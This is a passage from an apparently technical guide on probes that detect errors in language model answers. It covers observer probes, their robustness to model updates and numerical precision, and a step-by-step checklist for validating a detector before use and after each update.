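Interventions are more useful for choosing between detectors that score equally well on familiar data, like the two probes in Huang and colleagues' prices and cities tasks. In local recalibration, they could help choose which layer and token to read when there are too few labels to compare all the options. In joint training, they might help exclude directions that reflect only formatting, but none of the experiments described so far tested this on a domain left out of training.

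The argument for causal signals hardly applies to an observer probe. The observer didn't write the response, so intervening on the observer couldn't show what caused the error. But intervention evidence is necessary if the system will steer the model to correct errors instead of only flagging them, since Roy and colleagues' signals detected some errors but corrected none.

### Validating a detector before use and after updates

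Updating a model can change which detector works best. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) found that parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of a model's parameters, improved detectors that use only the model's output but had inconsistent effects on linear probes. A probe that outperformed output confidence before an update may therefore perform worse than it afterwards.

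An observer probe avoids part of this problem, because its activations come from a model that the update doesn't change. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one of the six writing models out of training, the AUROC for its responses changed by no more than about 0.02. All six models date from 2023, though, and a new model's error rate may still require a new threshold. The observer must also stay exactly the same, because loading it at a different numerical precision lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

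Before use:

1. Define what counts as an error, estimate how common errors are, and set a cost for a missed error and for a false alarm.
2. Collect answers from the intended model with its real prompts, documents and answer lengths. Have people check a sample of the labels.
3. Score output confidence and a classifier that uses only the text on the same answers. Keep the probe only if it improves on them or is needed before the model answers.
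4. Report results separately for each task and answer length. Include at least one domain absent from training.
5. If several signals perform equally well, prefer one that has at least a specific effect (level 2 on the scale of causal evidence) on the intended task.
6. Set the threshold on one part of the local data. On the rest, measure the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of flags that are correct at the real error rate.
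7. Test the whole system, including what happens to an answer after a flag.

After each update to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision:

1. Collect and label new answers, because the model may now make different mistakes.
2. Compare the frozen probe, a refitted probe and output confidence on them.
3. Set the threshold again, even if the AUROC hasn't changed.
4. Repeat any intervention that influenced the choice of detector.
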